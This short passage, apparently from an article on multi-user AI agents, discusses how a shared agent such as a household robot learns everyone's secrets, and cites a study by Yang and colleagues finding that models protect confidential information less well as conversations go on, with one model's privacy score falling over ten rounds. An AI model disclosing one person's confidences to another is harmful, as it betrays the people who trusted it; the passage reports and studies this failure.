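A single shared agent has the advantage of receiving everyone's requests, but it also learns everyone's secrets. If Paul tells the household robot where he has hidden Ruth's present, the robot has to avoid revealing it every time she asks where something is. Yang and colleagues found that models often protected confidential information less well as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, for instance, fell from 99.7 to 91.1 percent over ten rounds.
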